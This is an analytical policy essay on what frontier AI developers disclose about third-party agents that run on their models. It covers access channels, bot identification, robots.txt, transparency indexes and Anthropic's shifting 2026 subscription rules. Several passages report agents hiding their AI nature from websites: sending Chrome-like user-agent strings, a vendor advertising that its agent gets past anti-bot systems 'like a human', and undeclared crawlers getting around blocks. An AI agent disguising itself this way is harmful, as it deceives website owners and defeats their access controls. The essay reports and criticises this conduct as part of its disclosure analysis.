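# What frontier AI developers should disclose about third-party agents' use of their models

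## How does a third-party agent reach a frontier model, and who sees what?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing the web, making purchases or editing files, towards a goal that a user has set. Frontier model developers, or "developers" for short, are the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A model cannot open a web page on its own, so it needs a harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The agent operator is the person or company that runs the finished agent and is responsible for it.

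A third-party agent is one built or run by someone other than the model's developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A handful of developers therefore supply the models for many products that other companies design and sell under their own names. Those products act on websites whose owners have no contract with the model developer or the company selling the product. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that automated software now makes up more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. This figure is only a rough guide to how often agents visit websites, because it counts every kind of bot and Cloudflare sells tools for managing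 them.

The problem of disclosure comes from the way this chain divides up knowledge.

### A worked example: buying a train ticket

Suppose Ana wants to travel from Leeds to Edinburgh on Friday, arriving before noon and paying no more than £60. She opens an app from Farefinch, an invented six-person company that has built a travel-booking agent. Farefinch doesn't train models. It pays a developer for access to one and runs its harness on rented servers.

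Ana types her request and sees what the app displays. Unless Farefinch tells her, she does not know which model is processing her request, where her words go next or how long anyone keeps them. Farefinch sees her account, her request and her payment card if she has stored one.

The harness now puts together a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains Farefinch's standing instructions, Ana's request and a list of tools (open a page, click, type, ask the user). The harness sends the prompt to the developer's servers with an API key, a secret string that identifies Farefinch as a paying customer. The developer can therefore read the whole prompt and knows whose account to bill, but all it knows about Ana is what the prompt contains. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that operators also send a "safety identifier" for each user, made by hashing a username or email address.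 Hashing turns the name or address into a code that stays the same for each person but doesn't show who they are. If Farefinch sends this optional identifier, OpenAI can trace misuse to one unnamed customer of Farefinch. Otherwise, OpenAI may only be able to warn or cut off Farefinch as a whole.

The model's answer is an instruction, for instance to open the railway's timetable page. Farefinch's harness, not the developer's computers, carries it out in a browser on Farefinch's rented server, and the railway receives what looks like any other request for a page. The railway can see the server's network address, the name the browser gives for itself and the pages it requests. It cannot see the prompt, the model, the developer or the £60 limit. It receives Ana's name when the agent logs in to her account or fills in the passenger form, and the form alone does not show whether she typed it herself.

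The timetable page goes back to the harness, which sends its text or a screenshot to the model and asks for the next step. Buying one ticket may take dozens of these rounds. The developer has no connection to the railway, but it receives the railway's pages in the prompts and could often work out from them which site the agent is using. It cannot see what Farefinch's code did between calls. It also cannot be sure that the harness clicked what the model proposed, although it can usually make a good guess from the next screenshot.

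If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong Friday, Ana has her receipt, Farefinch has a log of actions, the railway has its server records and the developer may have the prompts. The fault could lie in Ana's wording, the harness, the model or an awkward calendar on the railway's site, and somebody would have to compare several of these records to find out which. Staufer and colleagues describe the same chain across the agents they studied, running from model provider to agent builder to final use, in which "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

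### The four access channels

Farefinch bought its API key directly from the developer. It could have used three other access channels, each of which would have changed what the developer knows.

One is the subscription login. Developers sell monthly plans for their own apps, and in principle an outside harness can use one: Ana signs in, the harness receives a token that stands in for her password, and her plan covers the model's work. The developer then knows Ana as its subscriber but may not know about Farefinch. Anthropic forbids this in *Legal and compliance*, the terms page for its coding agent Claude Code. Third-party developers may not offer a Claude login in their own applications or route requests through their users' Free, Pro or Max plans, and Anthropic may enforce the ban without prior notice. A user may still sign in with her own plan to a copy of Claude Code that another company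 hosts, provided the copy is unmodified, so that the login stays with Anthropic's own harness.

Farefinch could also have used a cloud reseller, a cloud company that offers the developer's model under its own account and billing. The largest example for Claude is probably Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the developer delivers the model, AWS copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, and the developer has no access to the logs, prompts or answers. If Ana's purchase had gone through Bedrock, the developer would have had no record of it and could not have told the railway anything about it afterwards.

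In June 2026 this arrangement changed for two models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they agree to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which keeps them for up to 30 days for trust and safety purposes. Anthropic says it needs the data to catch new attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The rule applies on every platform that offers the two models. Anthropic may still receive only part of a task, because if a safety filter declines a request to Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, Anthropic does not receive that answer.

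An AWS invoice doesn't establish who processes the prompts either. AWS customers can also reach the same family of models through a separate service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts for that service, while AWS handles sign-in and billing.

The remaining channel is a routing service such as OpenRouter, which gives an agent builder one account for many companies' models and forwards each request to a provider that can serve it. Farefinch can attach an identifier for Ana to each request, and OpenRouter's *User Tracking* says the service will fold it into a hashed identity and never forward the original. If Farefinch attaches nothing, all its customers share one identity upstream, and a block triggered by one of them can affect the whole account. OpenRouter records the size and timing of every request, but it stores prompts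 only when its customer opts in (for a 1% discount) or under certain safety exceptions. What the provider keeps depends on where OpenRouter sends the request, since each provider has its own rules on retention and training.

A request can also pass through more than one channel. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Vercel's router sends a user's identifier with a request for a Claude model even when Bedrock serves the model. But AWS gives Anthropic no customer data for most models on Bedrock, so the identifier presumably gets no further than AWS.

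### User-agent strings and robots.txt

At the other end of the chain, the railway has two old and weak tools for telling software from people. The first is the user-agent string, a line of text in which software names itself with each request. Google's search crawler sends a string that contains "Googlebot", and Chrome sends one that contains "Chrome" along with "Mozilla" and "Safari". Mozilla's *User-Agent* notes that almost every browser still begins its string with "Mozilla/5.0" for historical reasons. Nothing in the string proves that it is true. The second tool is robots.txt, a public file that lists which parts of a website each named automated visitor should leave alone. The railway might write one line that names ExampleBot and another that closes the booking pages to it. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the formal standard that Koster, Illyes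 and colleagues wrote much later, contains rules that crawlers "are requested to honor", and it adds, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." An agent that ignores the file meets no barrier, and one that calls itself Chrome will not match a line that names ExampleBot.

People disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to Ana's agent at all. The file was designed for crawlers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that a crawler does one repetitive job for one operator, whereas an agent that books a flight does so for whichever user gave it the task. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues that such assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so need not follow the file. That argument is stronger when an agent buys one ticket than when it checks ten thousand prices, and the railway may struggle to tell from the outside which of the two an agent has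 begun.

### Agents in the cloud and agents in the user's browser

Farefinch's agent runs in the cloud, as does OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. A website that deals with such an agent sees the host's network address instead of the user's. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes hosted agents as intermediaries that hide the user. VPNs did the same before them by relaying a person's traffic through another machine. A website could once block a VPN and ask the visitor to switch it off. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's argument that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents, though Cloudflare gives no date for that. Even before then, if one of Farefinch's customers abuses the railway's site and the railway blocks Farefinch's server,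 Ana's agent can't reach the site either.

A local agent runs on the user's own machine, often inside her everyday browser. Comet works this way, and so does OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves. The railway sees Ana's home connection and often a session in which she has already logged in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take over such logged-in browsers or reuse cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor. The railway can tell whose account is active, but it has no obvious sign that Ana is not the one clicking. Some agents make this even harder to detect by sending a user-agent string that looks like Chrome's.

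What the developer sees also depends on who runs the agent. If the developer built and hosts the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, it sees the model, the harness and the actions on the website. If a third party hosts the agent, the developer sees prompts sent under that company's account. If Ana runs OpenClaw on her laptop with her own API key, the developer sees a private customer, and Ana is the agent operator, with no company in between. Her logged-in browser can also put far more private information into the prompts than a clean browser on a rented server, since the agent may read her inbox to find the booking code. A rule requiring "the operator" to register or identify itself would therefore apply to a six-person company when a third party hosts the agent, and to a private individual when Ana runs it herself.

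### Two disclosure questions and three recipients

Farefinch's needs raise the access question of what a developer must tell agent builders about its terms and the model it serves. Before writing any code, Farefinch has to know which channels it can use, at what price and within what limits, who will read its customers' prompts, and what happens if the developer thinks it has broken a rule. It also has to know whether the model that answers today is the one it tested last month, and whether a router or fallback can replace that model with another. Terms can change abruptly, as they did when Fable 5 launched on Bedrock. InfoQ reported that the setting that sends data to Anthropic went live in the same minute as the model, without notice to customers' security teams. Three days later, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both new models from all users because of a US export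 control directive.

The railway's needs raise the question of what outsiders must be able to learn about an agent that runs on a developer's model. At a minimum, the railway would want to know that an agent is buying the ticket and who is responsible for that agent. It might also want proof that Ana allowed the purchase. The name of the model matters less for one ticket, but it would matter a good deal if a fault in one model made hundreds of agents misread the same booking form.

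The developer lacks much of this information. Farefinch knows that its agent is on the railway's site, but the developer could at best infer this from prompts, and on most of Bedrock it could not do even that. The developer can explain how agents on its model identify themselves, require in its terms that operators make their agents do so (for example, with cryptographically signed requests), and give websites somewhere to send complaints. If it had to vouch for every visit, it would need to monitor its customers far more closely than some channels now allow. The objections to Fable 5's data rule suggest that businesses would object to this too. InfoQ quoted a Reddit comment in which a German practitioner called the rule a "deal breaker".

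A disclosure also needs a recipient, and much confusion about "transparency" for agents comes from not specifying one. The recipient can be the public, an affected party or a regulator. Developers can give the public terms of access, model names and a contact address with little harm, even if competitors read them. An affected party needs the facts of its own case. Farefinch would need them if the developer cut off its key, as would the railway if an agent had flooded its booking system. Publishing those facts would expose Ana's journey and perhaps Farefinch's business. A regulator can receive what should stay confidential, such as the signs a developer uses to spot disguised agents, which would be most useful to people trying to evade detection.

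Pattison and colleagues propose that agents declare their purpose and the person they act for, and that websites in return disclose how they treat agents. Their scheme covers the user, the agent and the platform, but gives no separate role to the company whose model the agent runs on. No single law yet sets out everything that developer must disclose, either. In the United States, Pattison and colleagues find that disputes over agents fall mainly under a computer-misuse statute, websites' own terms of service and the doctrine of trespass. All three are older than AI agents, and they govern who may enter a website rather than what a model's developer must disclose.

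## What do developers disclose about agents today?

No single law sets out what a model's developer must disclose about agents, so outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to publish. Two groups of researchers have measured this, in the 2025 AI Agent Index and in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Neither index appears to have a newer edition, and the AI Agent Index website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026. Several companies have rewritten their documentation since the indexes were published, so some of the counts are out of date.

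### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products and kept 30. Each had to work with little supervision, handle general tasks and need no engineering skill to set up. It also had to have attracted wide public interest or come from a large or prominent company. Twelve are chat apps with tools, five are browser agents such as Comet, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, from price to emergency stops. Each of the seven annotators handled one set of fields for all 30 agents, and a colleague checked every entry. The team used only public material, up to 31 December 2025, and did not test the agents. Companies had four weeks to send corrections but gave substantive comments on only four agents.

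The team found no documentation that 21 agents disclose by default to users or outsiders that they are AI. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges (the network addresses their requests come from), so a website can check whether the name a visitor gives matches its address. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which makes their visits look like a person's. For 16, the team found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to screen out software) or how the agent accesses web pages. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website check them against a key that OpenAI publishes. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

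The figure of 21 is the number of agents with no documentation showing that they disclose their AI nature. Staufer and colleagues write that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default, but some of the 21 may do so without documenting it. Many enterprise platforms also leave the decision to their customers. If a hotel builds a booking assistant on such a platform, the hotel has to tell its guests that they are dealing with software, and the platform may have no default to document.

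The Index would not have included Farefinch's travel agent, because it excludes single-domain agents and favours well-known products and large companies. Staufer and colleagues accept that smaller agents may follow different patterns. A six-person company might publish less because it lacks the time, or more because being blocked by websites would seriously harm it.

### Why a duty might fall on the model's developer

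Placing a disclosure duty on model developers is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Agent operators are numerous and some are private individuals, but nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the developers of those models already have contracts with the operators or with resellers in between. If all three developers required operators to identify themselves to websites, the requirement would cover most of the products in the Index. For example, HubSpot's agent platform supports only OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's terms could reach every agent that HubSpot's customers build.

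But the model's developer doesn't control those agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that even HubSpot and its customers cannot fully see each other's contributions to the finished agent, and the model's developer is further removed from it than they are.

Builders can also switch models. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among several companies' models, so a duty that bound only one developer would push some builders towards its competitors. If developers have to police agents, they gain more power over companies that already depend on them, which is a reason to also make them publish their rules and explain their refusals.

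### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers' record on disclosure is mixed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. It scored each company out of 100 using 100 indicators, each with a written standard for what counts as enough disclosure. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

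Stanford CRFM asked companies to report on themselves for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). According to the project's website, 30% of the companies contacted agreed, down from 74% a year earlier. CRFM compiled the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic.

Scores ranged from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM), with an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall comes from the new edition's stricter indicators, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the lowest scores but have little reason to aim for the highest.

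How people use a model after its release was among the topics developers disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. Some of the indicators on use bear directly on third-party agents. Wan and colleagues ask developers to name the top five outside products that use the model, to say who may use it on each main distribution channel, and to publish figures on how often they enforce their usage policies. The five products would probably include some of the biggest agents that run on the model.

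But the total score is of little use to the railway. None of the 100 indicators covers how an agent identifies itself to a website, and the closest one concerns crawlers that collect training data. A company could therefore score 100 even if its agents identify themselves as Chrome. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and allows appeals, which would matter to Farefinch if a developer cut off its key.

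Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, possibly because business customers ask questions before they sign a contract. If so, websites would have trouble getting the same answers, because they aren't customers and have no business to withhold. But this explanation is a guess, since the gap was widest on training data and other inputs.

### Company documentation in 2026

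The most useful documents for website owners are the pages where each company lists its bots and agents. Google's pages have changed the most since the Index. According to its *Changelog*, Google introduced the name Google-Agent on 20 March 2026 for agents that run on its infrastructure and act at a user's request. Google publishes these agents' full user-agent strings and a file of their IP ranges. On 4 May it added instructions for checking signatures, so ChatGPT Agent is no longer the only agent that signs its requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns that only some requests are signed and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

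In February 2026, PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* noted that site owners had no reliable way to confirm that a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot was genuine. By November, Anthropic had closed this gap by publishing a list of its crawlers' IP addresses. It uses separate names for collecting training data (ClaudeBot), indexing pages for search (Claude-SearchBot) and fetching pages that a user has asked about (Claude-User). The Claude-User string, which Cloudflare's *Claude-User* reproduces, includes an Anthropic email address where site owners can send complaints.

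A fourth name, Claude-Agent, covers browsers that Anthropic hosts. One is used by Duet, a personal agent that Anthropic opened to some US subscribers on 21 October (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). It is unclear whether the name also covers Claude Cowork's built-in browser, which sits inside a desktop app (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*).

OpenAI publishes a user-agent string and IP addresses for ChatGPT-User, which reads pages when a user asks a question. For the browser that carries out tasks, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how to check signatures but gives no user-agent string or IP range. A signature proves where a request comes from, but not what the agent can do. According to an August 2026 version of the page, the browser could not yet sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November, OpenAI was encouraging sites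 to let it through sign-in and checkout. The security company HUMAN listed the browser as "ChatGPT Agent" both times, so a site that approved "ChatGPT Agent" in August and never reviewed its settings may have approved an agent that can now spend money.

The companies disagree most about robots.txt. Suppose the railway's file bars all automated visitors from the timetable pages, and Ana asks a chatbot to read one of them. Anthropic promises that Claude-User will obey the file. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore such rules because a person asked for the page. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed earlier wording that indicated ChatGPT-User would comply. The table below does not count this change as new because it came three weeks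 before the Index's cut-off date.

| Company and date of documentation | Name and IP ranges | Signed requests | robots.txt on user-requested visits | New since the Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and November 2026 | Both for ChatGPT-User; neither on the Cloud browser's page | Cloud browser signs | "May not apply" to ChatGPT-User | Signing for the Cloud browser |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Both for crawlers; Claude-Agent as the name for hosted browsers | None mentioned on the crawler page | Claude-User obeys | Crawler IP list; Duet |
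| Google, May and June 2026 | Both for Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment | Generally ignored | Google-Agent; signing |
| Perplexity, December 2025, from Staufer and colleagues | Name for Perplexity-User | None | Ignored by user-driven agents | Same date as the Index |

The evidence on Meta is older and second-hand. Scrunch's *Guide to AI User Agents*, a vendor's guide from mid-2025, points to pages where Meta names its bots and lists their IP ranges. That doesn't settle how Meta's newer personal agent, Muse, behaves. In *Duet is a polite agent* (November 2026), Loosemore was still urging Meta to have Muse declare itself to websites, but he reported no test of what Muse does.

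### What agents do in practice

Both indexes and the table above record what companies have documented, but an agent can behave better or worse than its documentation. Perplexity is the clearest example of worse behaviour. It publishes names for its crawler and its user-driven fetcher, but Staufer and colleagues cite a Cloudflare investigation that found undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic signatures to get around blocks. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in such findings, but a survey of documentation could not have detected this behaviour.

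Even an agent that does identify itself can be easy to miss. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison looked at the headers, or lines of information accompanying a web request, that ChatGPT Agent sent. Its user-agent string was an ordinary Chrome one, and OpenAI's name appeared only in the signature headers. If the railway searched its logs for user-agent strings containing "ChatGPT", it would find nothing, although a site that checked signatures would recognise the agent. Duet is easier to spot. Loosemore found that it adds "claude-agent" to its user-agent string, as Anthropic's documentation suggests it would, though this is one person's report on a preview version.

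Larger tests are beginning to appear. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven AI browsing agents against Cloudflare's bot detection, which caught one. This result measures how well the detector works, not how many agents are honest, but it suggests that a site that relies on its security provider to spot agents will miss many of them.

### Agents that other companies build

The company pages all describe only the agents and crawlers that the developer runs itself. If Farefinch builds its travel agent on GPT, the agent's requests come from Farefinch's rented server. OpenAI does not list that server in its IP files or sign the requests with its key, so the railway cannot use these pages to identify the visitor.

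Even for a developer's own agents, the pages identify only the company. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, which covers ChatGPT's connections to outside services and its cloud coding agent, cautions that an address on the list identifies an OpenAI-operated network, "not a specific user or workspace". With a third-party agent, the railway doesn't learn which company operates it unless Farefinch chooses to identify itself.

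## What should developers say about which agents may use their models?

Farefinch pays its model's developer by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, so its bill rises with every page its agent reads. Ana could instead run OpenClaw on her laptop with a $20 monthly plan. Within the plan's limits, she would pay the same whether it booked one ticket or worked all night. This difference in pricing made subscriptions attractive to people who run agents, and in 2026 it led to a series of disputes over which harnesses subscribers may use. Anthropic's case is the most instructive because the company changed its rules so often.

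### Anthropic's rules from January to October 2026

On 9 January, PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reported that some Claude subscribers' usual agents had stopped connecting a few hours earlier. The agents included OpenCode, a coding agent, and Clawdbot, which later became OpenClaw. These users learned of the restriction when their agents failed. One developer complained that he had only just finished setting up his tools, and another said he would cancel his subscription unless Anthropic fixed the problem quickly.

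In February, Anthropic spelled out the rule on its legal page for Claude Code. Subscribers could use a login from a Free, Pro or Max plan only in Claude Code and Claude.ai. The ban covered even Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

Some plans evidently kept working in OpenClaw, because Anthropic restricted them again in April. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, announced that plan limits would stop covering OpenClaw the next day. Subscribers could still use Claude there if they paid API prices or bought "extra usage" on top of their plan, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, subscribers had two weeks to claim the credit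 and could spend it in third-party products. The April rule was written more leniently than the February terms, which had banned such use outright, but it raised the price for everyone whose agent had kept working.

Later that month, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote in their documentation that Anthropic staff had told them people could again use their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw when it passes work to the official Claude Code program. So subscribers heard about the change second-hand, from the maintainers of the tool Anthropic had restricted.

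On 13 May, Anthropic announced another arrangement, to start on 15 June. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code and other agents, explained the terms to its users. Chat and the official Claude Code program would still draw on the subscription. Outside tools, the Agent SDK and "claude -p" (a command that lets scripts run Claude Code unattended) would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, at full API prices. Unused credit would expire each month, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reported. The arrangement restored official support for outside agents, but many subscribers saw it as a price rise. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described angry replies, some from people who said they were moving to OpenAI's coding agent,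 Codex.

Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* called the pause a relief for people who build on Claude, but probably a temporary one. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic was reworking the plan and had promised advance notice of any later change.

In the latest change, on 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans. It lists credits of $100 a month for Max, $200 for Ultra and none for Pro. The credits pay for agents that use an API key and do not change the subscription limits. They cannot pay for Claude Code, the Claude apps or third-party apps that use "linked billing", according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*.

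Suppose Ana now wants to know what it costs to run an outside agent on her Claude plan. A June note in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. The October note above it says the same of the Agent SDK and "claude -p" but doesn't mention third-party apps. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* says that the company prefers API keys for outside tools, may allow "certain third-party tools" at its discretion, and reserves the right to charge for them separately. Anthropic's legal page forbids outside developers from routing requests through their users' plans. OpenClaw's own guide, *Anthropic*, says that the plan covers its users. But when a blogger signed in to another agent, Pi, in July, a warning said that Anthropic would bill the use per token, according to *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few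 Easy Steps* (Invidious Musings, 2026).

Some of these answers may be compatible. OpenClaw can work through the official Claude Code program, which might count as ordinary use of the plan, while Pi signs in directly. Pi's warning could also be left over from April. But Ana should not have to work this out from five documents, especially when she could lose money or her account by guessing wrong.

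### Google and OpenAI

In February 2026, Google also restricted subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to its coding tool, Antigravity. So the conflict is not unique to Anthropic. Any company that sells the same model both by monthly subscription and by the token has a reason to limit what the subscription can be used for.

OpenAI's written terms in February were also strict. On its page for the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, it barred subscribers from reselling access or using ChatGPT "to power third-party services". By the autumn, OpenAI officially allowed some third-party use. Under its *Sign in with ChatGPT*, some partner tools can request permission to use a user's plan, and the user can limit how much they use. Sharing is off by default, according to *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* adds that this permission does not cover sharing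 passwords or reselling access. OpenClaw lists Codex among the services whose subscriptions it supports.

This is clearer for users than Anthropic's discretion over unnamed tools, since Ana sees a request and approves it. It is less clear for builders, because OpenAI started with a limited set of partners and invites others to fill in an interest form, without stating there how it will choose among them. If Farefinch applied and a larger travel company was accepted first, Farefinch could not tell whether it had failed a security check or had too few customers.

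OpenAI's terms have also changed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, advertised the company's commitment to an open ecosystem. On the same day, OpenAI emailed subscribers about a cut to the Codex allowance on one Pro plan, but later cancelled the cut. Axios had warned in May that OpenAI's generosity might last only "for now", because every developer faces the same costs when agents replace human users.

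### How a developer recognises a client

A client is a program that sends requests to the model, such as the developer's own app, OpenClaw or Farefinch's harness. Developers can use roughly four kinds of evidence to tell clients apart.

The login token is the most direct way to identify the app. The developer ties it to Ana's account and often to a particular app, so it can check whether the app using the token is the one that received it. An API key identifies only the account.

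Clients also send a name and version number with their requests. Like a user-agent string, the name alone doesn't prove which client sent the request. Anthropic therefore bans tools that "misrepresent their identity" to its servers.

Official apps usually send telemetry (automatic reports on errors, speed and the features in use). An outside harness may send none, or send it in another form. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, gave this as a reason for the January block, saying that without the usual telemetry, staff had trouble helping subscribers who asked about rate limits or bans.

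The remaining evidence is the pattern of traffic. A person tends to send requests in bursts, with breaks between them. An unattended agent may work through the night, and a resold account may serve many people at once. OpenAI says the data it collects when someone signs in to a partner tool includes the network address, the location inferred from it, the browser version, device identifiers and "security signals", a term that could cover many kinds of data.

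None of this evidence is conclusive. A programmer who leaves Claude Code running on a large job can produce the same pattern as an outside agent, and a family on holiday can look like several strangers sharing an account. Developers have to judge from the combined evidence, and they will sometimes be wrong. An honest customer therefore needs to be told the reasons for a decision and be able to appeal it, even when the rule is clear.

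### Do the companies' reasons and the critics' complaints hold up?

Anthropic was short of computing power, and agents use a lot of it. Axios contrasted a person who sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day with a coding agent that can generate thousands of requests. It also reported that Anthropic had struggled to keep enough capacity because programmers who use agents heavily preferred its models. Cherny similarly wrote in April that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way people use these tools.

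But capacity doesn't fully explain a rule about who made the harness. Most Claude plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly one, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, and a subscriber who reaches them in OpenClaw has used no more of her allowance than one who reaches them in Claude Code. The capacity argument works only if outside agents reach the limits more often. That's plausible, because a developer can sell more usage than it has capacity for if most subscribers stay below their limits, and an agent that runs all night uses far more than most subscribers do. On its legal page, Anthropic assumes "ordinary, individual usage", which suggests that it set its prices this way. Even so, this is an objection to automation, and people can automate Claude Code too.

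VentureBeat reported a more technical reason, which is that some harnesses use computation inefficiently. An agent resends its instructions and history at every step, and a developer can save computation by caching, or storing the part it has already processed. Anthropic designs its own tools to use caching as often as possible, but a harness that keeps changing the start of its prompt loses the benefit. OpenClaw's guide gives the API prices of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens of new input, $5 to store a million tokens for five minutes and $0.20 to read them back. If an agent takes 50 steps in quick succession and sends the same 100,000 tokens each time, the input costs $20 without caching and about $1.50 with it. These are prices, not Anthropic's costs, but they make the complaint credible.

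However, caching can't justify every version of the rule. A well-made outside harness could cache as efficiently as Claude Code, and Anthropic could charge inefficient ones more. The May plan would also have moved "claude -p" to API prices, even though it is Anthropic's own program. In May, Anthropic seems to have been distinguishing between people and scripts more than between efficient and inefficient harnesses.

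The size of the price gap is less certain. Zed estimated that subscriptions gave agent users roughly 15 to 30 times as much usage as the same money spent on the API, which would mean a $20 plan covered $300 to $600 of work. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise by up to 50 times. Zed itself sells access to models, and the 50-fold figure is a worst case, so neither figure reliably shows what a typical subscriber lost. Both are large enough to explain why Anthropic wanted to end the discount and why users were upset.

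Abuse is a separate concern. In August, subscribers complained that Codex's usage limits seemed to vary between accounts. IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex and ChatGPT team, replied that OpenAI had investigated, and that reselling or sharing subscriptions through a tool called sub2api triggers its risk controls. Reselling is a good reason to restrict an account, but it doesn't justify restricting Ana, who has one account and one laptop.

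The critics' complaint about short notice is the easiest to confirm. Anthropic gave users no warning in January, less than a day in April, and 33 days in May. Protests during those 33 days may have helped to change its mind. The complaint about unclear rules is also valid, because Anthropic's pages still differ on what is allowed.

Critics also accused Anthropic of favouring its own agent. The Next Web reported that OpenClaw's creator called the April decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He had joined OpenAI in February, so his new employer stood to gain if Claude users left. But Anthropic's terms did treat the agents differently. Under the April rule, a subscriber using the same model paid only the plan price in Claude Code but paid extra in OpenClaw. Under the May plan, a Zed user would have kept the plan price when running Claude Code in a terminal inside Zed, but not when connecting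 it to Zed's agent panel.

It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic intended to weaken its competitors. The May plan would also have hurt users of its own Agent SDK, which fits a shortage of computing capacity better than an attempt to weaken rivals. But Anthropic could have had both motives, since a company that needs to save computing power may prefer to limit how much other developers' products use.

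### Seven things developers could disclose

**Permitted clients and channels.** Farefinch should be able to learn from one dated page whether its harness may use an API key, a customer's subscription, a cloud reseller or a router. Anthropic fairly clearly requires a company like Farefinch to use an API key or a supported cloud provider, but its rules are less clear for individuals who use open-source tools. Developers should publish conditions that any tool can meet, such as giving its true name and leaving the login to the developer's own software. A list of approved tools would be simple to read, but it would go out of date quickly and favour well-known products. The page could also give a few worked cases, including OpenClaw's.

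**Limits and prices.** Developers publish API prices in detail, and Anthropic publishes the amount of its monthly credits. Subscription limits are vaguer. For example, it is unclear whether "ordinary, individual usage" excludes an agent that runs for eight hours or only an agent that serves several people. Developers have a fair reason to avoid fixed numbers, since their capacity changes from month to month, but they could still say which activities count towards a limit, which ones cost extra, and whether users who reach the limit are cut off or charged more. Anthropic explains what happens at the limit for people who have turned on usage credits, and warns that a lingering notice can make it look as though they have lost access.

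**Notice of changes.** A builder needs time to rewrite software, warn customers and perhaps change its prices. A month's notice, as in May, seems a reasonable minimum for a commercial change, except in security emergencies or under legal orders. Anthropic already offers to email people when it updates its commercial terms, usage policy and several other documents, but not when it updates the Claude Code legal page or the help pages, where much of the 2026 news appeared. Adding them would take almost no effort. Anthropic's June promise of advance notice would be more useful if it specified a number of days.

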